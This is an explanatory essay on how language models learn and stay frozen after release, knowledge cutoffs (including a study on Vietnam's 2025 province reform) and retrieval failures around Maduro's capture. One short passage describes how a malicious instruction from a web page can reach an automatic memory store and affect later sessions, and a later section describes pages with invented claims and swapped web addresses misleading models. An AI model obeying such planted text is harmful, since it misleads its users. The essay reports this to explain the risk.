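# Whether AI systems can learn only from existing data, and how far they can adapt after release

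## How a language model learns and what stays fixed after release

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. How a model responds to an input depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that ordinary use does not change. Because developers train models largely on material that people have already recorded, a common view is that AI can learn only from the past. Another view is that AI systems now learn as they are used and will soon improve themselves without help. Both views are hard to judge without knowing where a system's new information came from, where it went, who checked it and how long it lasted.

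### From training to release

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to update language models, divide training into three stages. The first and largest is pre-training. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then changes the weights so as to reduce a penalty, averaged over the $T$ tokens of a passage:

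$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token that came at position $t$, and $P$ is the probability the model gave it based on the earlier tokens. Suppose a passage contains "Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook". If the model gave "Cook" a probability of 50%, the penalty at that token is 0.69. At 99%, the penalty is 0.01. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this process stores a great deal of grammar and fact in the weights. The formula has no term for truth or for the date, so a sentence that was accurate when written still counts as the right answer after the world has changed.

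After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. Developers address this with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data, in this case instructions paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt determines how its weights change. In one version that Chen and colleagues describe, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. Scores can also come from automatic checks, such as running a program the model has written and counting the tests it passes.

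The "existing data" that a language model learns from can include material created to train it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the model that the company released in September 2026. The text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens. The web crawl ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, and the company also used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex where users' settings allowed it. OpenAI added synthetic data from its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and examples of office work that it had professionals create.

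After training, the developer stops changing the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A company may train a new version on user feedback, but that version goes through the same steps. Until a new version is released, a user can correct a coding assistant's mistake repeatedly and see it again the next day. Praising a model in a chat doesn't change its weights either, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

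Developers have decent reasons to freeze a model's weights at release. People get the same model that evaluators tested, and hostile users cannot teach it to be abusive. New training can also damage what a model already does well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. But outsiders mostly have to trust that the weights stay frozen. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to update the weights behind an existing model ID and to release any new version under a new ID. The same page warns that behaviour may still shift slightly, because Anthropic can change the systems around the model: the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers, and the rules for picking a token from the model's probabilities.

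### Four places to store a change

John Ternus took over from Tim Cook as chief executive of Apple on 1 September 2026 (ABC News, *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook*, 2026). A frozen model whose training data stop at the end of 2025 will presumably still name Cook as chief executive. Someone who wants it to give the right name can put the correction in four places.

The quickest way to give a released model new information is through its **context**, meaning all the text and other input the model can see while it produces an answer. A user can type that Ternus now runs Apple, or a search tool can fetch a news story and add it to the context, which is called retrieval. The model then uses that text in its answer, but its weights don't change. Anyone who can get words into the context can make this kind of change, including whoever wrote the web page that the search tool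 found. The change lasts until the conversation ends or the text drops out to make room. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list a context of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026. That is about a dozen novels, using Transformer's conversion.

To carry the fact into next week's conversation, the system needs **external memory**, a store of notes or records outside the model. If a note that Ternus heads Apple is saved in one session, a program can look it up at the start of a later session and copy it into the context. The user can ask for such a note, the model can write one through a tool, and a firm can keep a shared store for all its staff. A note lasts until someone changes or removes it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that the Claude app lists everything it has stored about a user, who can edit or delete each item. Because notes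 persist, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) warn in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that where untrusted text can reach the store automatically, a malicious instruction from one web page can go on affecting later sessions.

A company that wants every user to get the right name will more likely use the **harness**, the program around the model. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) says that the harness assembles the context, offers the model tools, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. A chatbot's harness includes the system prompt, a text added to the context at the start of every conversation. A line about Ternus added there would reach all users at once and stay until the company removed it. Users normally cannot change the system prompt.

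Companies do store news this way. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the standing text for that model in the company's chat apps. The text includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, these events came after the model's training data ended, so the model has no other source for them. The 30 October version of the text lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models. The version of 9 November, the day Fable 5.2 came out, lists Fable 5.2 instead. If Anthropic keeps its commitment about model IDs, Opus 5 had the same weights on both days, yet the chat app was up to date within hours of the release.

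The last place to store new information is in the **weights** themselves. If a developer trains a model on text about Apple's change of chief executive, the model can then name Ternus without a note or a search. Usually only the developer can do this, though there are partial exceptions, such as Google's Vertex AI service, which lets customers train a small set of extra weights that sits on top of a frozen Gemini model. The change lasts as long as anyone runs that version. It is also the hardest to reverse, because a firm can delete a document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one learned pattern from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes.

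Apple announced the succession in April, according to Pulse Nigeria's *A new Era begins* (2026). OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran to about May, and the model's latest training data date from 6 August. The released weights may therefore contain the announcement, but they cannot contain a report of the handover, which took place two days before the model's release.

A fact in the system prompt can be removed once a newer model has learned it in training. The system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this line was missing from the prompt for Claude 4.7, and he attributed its removal to the newer model's more recent training data. A line about Ternus would probably be removed later for the same reason.

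*In-Context Learning for Robots* treats how long a change lasts as independent of which of the four places holds it. Changes to weights aren't always permanent, since a system can adjust some weights during a single task and then discard the adjustment. Notes outside the model can outlast several versions of it.

### Where the information comes from

The news about Ternus reached each of the four places from a written record. Where information comes from matters more than where it ends up for the question of whether AI can learn only from existing data. It can come from records that existed when the developer trained the model, from records the system can fetch now, such as this morning's news, or from the system's own actions. When the system plays a game, runs a test or carries out an experiment, it gets back a result that was in no record beforehand.

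Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) isolated this third source in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 109 tasks in four environments: fixing bugs in one code library, handling files through a suite of apps, measuring temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory, and repairing faulty queries to one database. The model got no demonstrations and no help from a stronger model. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It could then learn from the attempts and from feedback, such as how many tests had passed, and use what it learned on the next task.

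With nothing carried over from earlier attempts, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts on average. When the researchers kept the weights frozen and placed records of earlier attempts in the context, the best setup reached 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which also changed the weights, raised this to 51.6%. Most of the gain came from the records of the model's own past attempts. However, with those records in context, the model often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. Reinforcement learning helped restore those steps.

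The title question combines two claims that people tend to treat as one. The first is that a learner can use only the evidence it has received, which is true of every learner, not only AI systems. No chemist knows a melting point before somebody has measured it or worked it out from something else, and a model that has received no information about Ternus's appointment is in the same position.

The other claim, that a model cannot get beyond what people have already recorded, is about AI and is disputed. In its favour, pre-training penalises every departure from the recorded text, retrieval only supplies more records, and much of the later feedback is human opinion. Against it, an environment can return results that nobody has written down, and a system can keep those that pass a verifier. A verifier is whatever decides that an output is right, such as a test, a proof checker, an experiment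 or a person. The open question is whether such results are ever new to people, or whether the model only recombines what its training data held, with people still choosing the problems and building the verifiers. The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues does not settle this, because although the system improved using the results of its own actions, people had written the tasks and a grader already existed.

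### Two definitions of learning

Some of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. Transformer describes it as essentially the updating of a model's weights, and compares a chatbot that has a database of notes to a man who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Xu and colleagues similarly call external records a "memo" and compare them to a diary, which helps only if its owner opens it at the right page.

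Others count any lasting gain in competence as learning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a frozen model with an external memory that stored verdicts on its past work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, the system succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as the same kind of system with a fixed set of documents, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. The paper calls the result "lasting capability". Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, likewise holds that an agent can learn in its weights, its harness or its stored instructions. His company, LangChain, sells tools for the harness and stored instructions, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the results in *Learning on the Job* do not depend on his claims.

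Xu and colleagues accept that a system with good notes can improve a lot. Their objection is partly about vocabulary and partly mathematical. Suppose a field has 100 basic concepts, which form 4,950 pairs, and the system must give the right result for any pair. It answers correctly for every pair in its notes. For the rest, the frozen model has to work out the answer from the examples it is shown, and suppose it succeeds half the time. To be right on 90% of all pairs, the system then needs at least 3,960 of them in its notes. Training the weights could take far fewer examples if the pairs follow a simple rule that training can find.

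The theorem depends on the "half the time" figure. If the frozen model can learn the rule from a few examples and get 90% of unseen pairs right, weight training loses its advantage, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They do not compare the two methods on a leading model with equal computing power. In the trials by Mirtaheri and colleagues, stored experience helped more than weight training when each was used alone. The two results do not contradict each other, because Mirtaheri and colleagues did not measure the frozen model's accuracy on unseen pairs, but they do make it hard to treat notes as merely a substitute for weight training.

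Removing a system's stored notes shows whether an improvement depends on them, and restoring the old weights shows whether it depends on changes to the weights. A chatbot that names Ternus as the head of Apple because of a stored note will lose that answer when the note is removed. By the weight definition, the model has learned nothing since its release, but by the competence definition, the system has learned who runs Apple and can give the answer for as long as the note exists.

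## Vietnam's redrawn provinces and the meaning of a knowledge cutoff

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 of its districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. The whole province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, including the commune of Hòa Hiệp, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. The reform is a good test of what a knowledge cutoff means because it changed thousands of facts on one known date, and official tables give the right answer for each. The cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data. The natural reading is that the model has information about events before that date and none about later ones.

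In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models questions in Vietnamese about the reform. The main set covered 80 communes and wards whose old province had been merged into one with a different name. Another 40, whose province had kept its name, served as a control. Each question came in three forms. The first asked only which province the place was in, the second began with "as of" and a month close to the time of the test, and the third began with "after the 2025 reorganization". They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the 80 places when the question mentioned the reorganization.

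### Knowing the new map and answering from the old one

Twenty models passed, and most of the others seem to lack the new fact altogether. Of the 26 open models that Phan and Nguyen ran locally, 25 gave the new province in at most 5% of answers, however the question was worded. These models would need a web search or further training to answer with the new provinces.

The 20 models that passed had a different problem. When asked the plain question, 14 of them gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Depending on the model, between 14% and 100% of answers named only the old province, without indicating that anything had changed. Putting the month before the question usually led the models to use the new map. Answers naming only the old province fell to 19% or less for all but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (54%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (62%), and six models got every question right. Phan and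 Nguyen call this pattern a "temporal default", meaning that the model has learned both maps but answers from the old one unless the question specifies a time.

Some newer models do better. Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the new province in 52% of its plain answers and Sonnet 5.5 in 51%, while the other seven Claude models with knowledge of the reform did so in at most 10%. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 2%, but in 70% it gave the old province and then mentioned the change, which is a much less harmful mistake.

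A model could reasonably give the old province, because the questions name a district that no longer exists and so might seem to be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards whose names existed both before and after the reform, without mentioning a district. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85–93% of answers. That explanation therefore fits those two models, but not the DeepSeek model, which still gave the old province for 82% of these names, or Haiku 5.5, which did so for 49%.

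A model could also answer correctly by guessing a plausible neighbouring province once a question mentions a reorganization. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass, went from 0% to 43% correct when the question named the reform, and two other models that failed showed smaller gains. When the question gave only the month, all three stayed at 8% or below. Correct answers to the month-only questions are therefore better evidence of knowledge. Both wordings also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly move some places into a neighbouring province when their own province had kept its name.

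Where the date appears also matters. Many chatbots have today's date in their system prompt. When Phan and Nguyen tried this on 12 models with reasoning (the working a model writes out before its answer) switched off, ten still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. Putting an "as of" date in the question worked better for all eight models in a direct comparison, and with reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. When the researchers offered six models a tool for looking up the date, five never used it. Phan and Nguyen designed these trials after seeing the main results and ran each setting once, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact percentages.

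### The dates that developers give

A late cutoff did not prevent any of this. Anthropic lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, almost a year after the reform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four months after its cutoff. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a little over four months after its cutoff at the end of June. The gap keeps growing for as long as people use a model. By the middle of November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's cutoff was about six and a half months old and Fable 5.2's was about four and a half. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, so anyone still using it then was relying on a cutoff more than nine months old.

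A cutoff date also depends on what the developer chooses to count. The cutoff that OpenAI states for GPT-6 Astra, for example, is earlier than the model's latest training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* defines the training data cutoff as the broader range of the data, and the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic put the training cutoff at July 2025 and the reliable one at January 2025. Data about the last six months was presumably thin because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a crawl that stops in July includes only a small part of what they will eventually write about June.

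### Old copies in new data

Even well before the cutoff, a model's knowledge of a subject can be years out of date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They measured the match by perplexity, which comes straight from the training penalty $\mathcal{L}$ in the previous section:

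$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{\mathcal{L}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)^{-1/T}$$

Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes perplexity as how "surprised" a model is by a text. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token in the text a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 4 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

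In an invented example, the 2024 version of an encyclopedia entry on Bình Dương, another province that Ho Chi Minh City absorbed, begins "Bình Dương is" and the 2026 version begins "Bình Dương was". Each word is one token, and a model gives each of the first two words a probability of 50%, then gives "is" 80% and "was" 10%. The 2024 version has a perplexity of $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8)^{-1/3}$, or about 1.7, and the 2026 version about 3.4. The model therefore fits the 2024 version better, even if its developer states a cutoff in 2026.

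Cheng and colleagues did this with about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They collected a version of each article for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and ran the first 512 tokens of each version through each model. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

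Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023, yet its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were older than 2023.

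The old versions came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and leave the copies up for years, so a crawl from 2023 contains versions going back to 2016. Developers run programs to remove repeated text, but these miss many copies. One pair of documents they missed differed only in spacing. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes every page from Wikipedia's own site but still contains Wikipedia text from elsewhere.

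Repeating newer text can also make a model's effective cutoff later. The Pile includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. A version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because the old copies from the web then carried more weight. New York Times articles didn't have this problem because they don't come in monthly versions. Perplexity on them began to rise in early 2020, when the crawl data ended.

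If newer models have the same problem, the Vietnamese results are not very surprising, because nearly everything written about Hòa Hiệp puts it in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. Phan and Nguyen suggest this explanation but did not examine any training data, and they could not have done so for the leading models because the companies don't release it. Cheng and colleagues could check their results only where the data were open.

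### Several end dates in one model

Developers also train models in stages, and the data for each stage can end at a different date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", one for each year from 1950 to 2050, and compared the probabilities of past forms such as "was" with those of "is" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more probable is the model's implied current year. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, that year was 2022 after the main stage of pre-training and 2024 after a shorter stage on selected data. For the smaller version, it moved from 2021 to 2023.

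Across 13 models, the tense method missed the stated end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, and the perplexity method by 2.71. With the perplexity method, Cheng and colleagues set out to find which version of Wikipedia a model reflects. If that version predates the stated end of the data by four years, a four-year gap is the correct finding, so the larger average doesn't necessarily make perplexity the worse tool.

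Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used news to test for end dates instead. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One question was who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model that drafted the questions also graded each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers then used a statistical method for detecting sudden shifts in a series to find dates when the average grade dropped. Of the 35 models, 21 had two such drops and one had three. In the table, the self-reported cutoff is the date the model gave when asked.

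| Model | Developer's cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
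| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of questions in those periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic trained it on a full set of data ending in early 2023 and then on a thinner set.

Their own results give a reason to doubt this, though it may be right. Eleven of the 35 models, from nine different developers, have a break dated either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training in the same fortnight. A shared data source, or harder questions from that point on, seems at least as likely an explanation. The later breaks vary much more from model to model, and many fall close to the developer's date, so they are better evidence about training. All of these models are now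 more than a year old.

### What models report about their own knowledge

As the table shows, asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to find it, and asking about individual facts works a little better. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026. The facts covered inflation and other monthly figures, month-end share prices, and interest-rate decisions. A model first had to pick the right value from a short list. In a separate question, it had to pick a value again, together with a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers used only 1,340 of the facts, leaving out figures that had barely changed since the month before, because a model could get those right by repeating the old value.

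Of the 1,340 facts, GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% but reported knowing only 38%. Guessing explains part of this gap. Blind guessing would score about 27%, so if GPT-5 guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 67%. The facts it reported not knowing allow a more reliable comparison. It was right on 75% of those from before its measured cutoff and 33% of those from after it, which suggests it had a good deal of knowledge that it did not report.

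Small models erred in the other direction. Qwen3.5-9B reported knowing 69% of the facts but got 37% right. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, but it still reported knowing facts from as late as early 2023. Its developer, Meta, gives its cutoff as December 2023, while Pęzik and colleagues found the last break in its performance on news questions in September 2023. Newspapers repeat the name of a murdered executive far more often than one month's inflation figure, so a model's knowledge of such names could plausibly be two years more current than its knowledge of inflation figures.

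### Telling a model to forget what came later

Researchers often test models' forecasting on past events to avoid waiting for outcomes. The test doesn't measure forecasting if the model already learned the outcome in training, so many researchers tell it to answer as if the date were earlier. When Qian and colleagues did this with GPT-5, the rate at which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, so the instruction changed how the model labelled its answers without removing its knowledge.

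Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to get better results by changing the wording of the prompt. A basic instruction to ignore everything after a date worked on 65–81% of direct questions about events, depending on the model, but on only 39–62% of questions where the later event matters indirectly. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2019 should expect Tokyo to hold the Olympics in 2020, even though the question never mentions a pandemic. Making the model first restate its cutoff and then list relevant facts with their years raised the range for indirect questions to 59–70%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead lowered its success rate from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the extra thinking brought up the events it was supposed to ignore.

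Asai and colleagues also told Llama 3.3 to pretend that its knowledge ended zero to nine years before each of 900 historical events, then asked whether the event had ever happened. The basic instruction worked 72% of the time and the improved one 90%. However, the right answer was always "no", so a prompt that merely made the model more likely to say "no" would also have scored well.

The tense experiments suggest why such instructions have only a superficial effect. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different current year in the system prompt, models gave that year in 94.6% of cases when asked, but their verb tenses implied it in only 1.7%. Qian and colleagues recommend testing forecasting on events after a model's measured cutoff, or using a model whose training data end before the test period. They tried several models of the second kind, all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer,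 but these scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

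## The capture of Maduro and the chatbots that did not search

The Vietnamese questions tested what models had stored in their weights. Many chatbots can also search the web, which should let them report events from after their cutoff. But on 3 January 2026, some failed to report that the United States had attacked Venezuela early that morning and flown its president, Nicolás Maduro, out of the country. Donald Trump announced the capture on social media hours after the attack (Fortune, 2026).

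That day, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that WIRED used the free default versions because most people use those. Claude and Gemini confirmed the event, and Gemini cited 15 sources. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", added that Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines had confused the user. Perplexity, a chatbot built for searching the web, also rejected the premise and said Maduro was president "as of late 2025".

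### Two explanations

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model's training data stop at its cutoff, which was September 2024 for this version of ChatGPT. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats his comment to WIRED that pure language models are "inevitably stuck in the past".

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed, in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On 5 January, the center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that the real problem was the system's inconsistency about when to search, not its old training data.

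WIRED's own results are even better evidence for this view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 both had cutoffs of January 2025, a year before the raid, so neither could have learned of it in training. ChatGPT couldn't answer from its weights because of its cutoff, but the other two had the same limitation and answered correctly because they searched.

The test on 5 January is weaker evidence about what went wrong on the 3rd, because by then there was far more coverage and OpenAI could have changed the harness. Marcus found that the problem seemed to be fixed within a couple of hours and assumed that staff had patched it, but he had no direct evidence. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), in the Spanish regional newspaper Levante-EMV, describes denials for most of the day and correct answers about 24 hours later. None of these accounts shows whether ChatGPT searched on 3 January and found nothing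 useful or did not search at all.

Perplexity's spokesman was more specific, telling WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that the system therefore used less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data. Searching costs money and slows answers, so chatbots use automatic rules to decide when to search, and the companies don't disclose those rules. CJR calls the failure a product defect because these companies advertise live search as a way to keep answers current. That seems fair for a plain question about the biggest story of the day.

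### How retrieval works

A chatbot has to get through five steps to answer a question from the web:

1. **Decide whether to search.** *Look It Up* (2025) describes this decision as part of the model itself in systems with built-in search, though a company can also put a separate router in front of the model.
2. **Write a query.** "Maduro captured" will probably find the news, while "president of Venezuela" may bring up years of older pages.
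3. **Rank and fetch pages.** A search engine returns a list of results, and the harness downloads the pages that the model selects.
4. **Place the text in the context.** Often this is only a short extract from each page.
5. **Reconcile the text with the weights.** The model produces an answer using both, and they may disagree.

When Claude answered WIRED correctly, the information from the news reports went only into that conversation's context, so the next person to ask needed a new search. The only checks on those reports were the journalists who wrote them, the search engine's ranking and the model itself.

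The name "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model with 400 million weights to a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which they had split into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. One version of their system gives an answer this probability:

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

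Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer of $N$ tokens, and $z$ is one of the $k$ best-matching passages, with $k$ set to 5 or 10 in training. The first factor, $p_\eta(z \mid x)$, is the weight the search component gives a passage. To calculate it, the system turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and measures how well the lists match. The second factor is the probability of the answer when the model has that passage in its context. The system multiplies the two factors for each passage and adds up the results.

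Suppose someone asks whether Maduro is still president, and the system finds two passages. It gives an old profile a weight of 0.7 and a report of the capture a weight of 0.3. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the profile in its context and 0.1 with the report. The overall probability of "yes" is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, so the system gives the wrong answer even though it found the right report.

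Lewis and colleagues could update their system's knowledge by replacing its copy of Wikipedia, without retraining the model. Their system searched for every question, so it could not have made the mistake that the Tow Center attributes to ChatGPT. Current chatbots usually put several results into one context instead of averaging over separate passages, but they still depend on the right page ranking high enough to be included.

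### How small failures add up

In an invented example, each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, provided the earlier ones did. The chance that all five succeed is $s = 0.9^5$, or 59%. If any step fails, the model falls back on its weights and is right with probability $m$:

$$P(\text{right}) = s + (1-s)\,m$$

For a fact that hasn't changed since training, $m$ might be 80%, and the system is right 92% of the time. For the capture of Maduro, $m$ might be 5%, which lowers the system's accuracy to 61%. If the system searches only 20% of the time and the other steps stay the same, its accuracy on the unchanged fact falls from 92% to 83%, which users might not notice, while its accuracy on the capture falls from 61% to 17%.

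The fallback can work even when the model has never seen the answer. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions on one test for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) asked models without internet access which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock in 2025. Several correctly answered the CIA, presumably because it is known for covert operations abroad.

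The formula overstates the benefit of search in one respect, because it assumes that a failed search does no harm. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. It got 48.6% right without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search tool. With two outside tools, it did worse than without search, getting 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo.

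### When chatbots choose to search

Products differ in how often they search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared systems on the same 1,000 user prompts and found that GPT searched for 140 of them and Claude for 825. Many prompts don't need a search, so the lower figure isn't necessarily worse. ChatGPT's search rate has risen over time and is higher for travel than for health.

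*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) separated questions that need a search from those that don't. Its 400 multiple-choice questions covered well-known facts or news from after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the questions about well-known facts, which is close to ideal. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and often declined to answer instead.

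Even GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did worse when a question gave no hint about time. Their score for handling news questions, which rewards searching when needed, fell from about 0.72 to just under 0.6. WIRED's question gave no date, which may have contributed to ChatGPT's mistake. In the Vietnam case, adding a month to the question usually led models to use the new map.

Searching every time would not be a good solution, because it adds cost and delay. Retrieval can also add irrelevant material, as *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) notes. The paper found that models also use relevant tools when they don't need them.

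### Results on recent news

Zhang and colleagues measured how much search helps once a model uses it. They generated questions from news articles and had a person check 200 of them, all about events in November and December 2025. Without internet access, models got between 3.5% and 21.5% right. They then ran 13 models in the same setup, which allowed up to five searches and five page visits per question. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning rose from 10% to 84.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13% to 82%, and GPT-5.2 from 21.5% to 74%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached only 11%.

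The software around a model mattered as much as the model itself. GPT-5.2 rose to 90% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40% with Anthropic's, though it had answered WIRED's question correctly in the chat app. Zhang and colleagues could not see inside either service and didn't control how many searches each made, so the cause is unclear. Some failures were more basic, such as Kimi K2 Thinking making search or page requests in the wrong format in 44% of its attempts.

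These models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But results from the same model differ so much that it is hard to give one figure for how well an AI system handles the news.

### When the sources disagree

Hu and colleagues also looked at where the failures happened. They first checked whether the system had found the information it needed. Then they ran the model again with only the correct pages, and once more with those pages mixed in with everything else it had retrieved. If it succeeded with the correct pages alone but failed with the mix, the other pages had misled it.

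The researchers found a problem after retrieval in 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, and a bad query or a missing page in 27.8%. Some failures involved both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. These figures exclude cases where the reference answer was wrong, usually because it had become outdated.

They then built fixed sets of pages to find out what misleads a model. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right. For the third column, GPT-5.4-mini first removed the pages it rated irrelevant or unreliable.

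| Pages in the context | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, filtering first | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8 | – | 70.1 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.8 |
| With old news under new dates and invented claims as well | 43.1 | 57.6 | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 43.1 | 34.7 |

An off-target page answers a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the user asked about the world. Each setting had about the same amount of misleading text, so the differences in accuracy came from the kind of page. Outdated pages alone had a fairly small effect, perhaps because choosing the newest page is often enough. The models relied heavily on labels such as web addresses. When the researchers swapped the addresses of good and bad pages and left the text alone, accuracy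 fell by 23.6 percentage points. Some of the hardest cases may have been unfair, since a reader without addresses can't always tell an invented claim from a true one. Two people checked 30 questions and could find the right answer to all of them.

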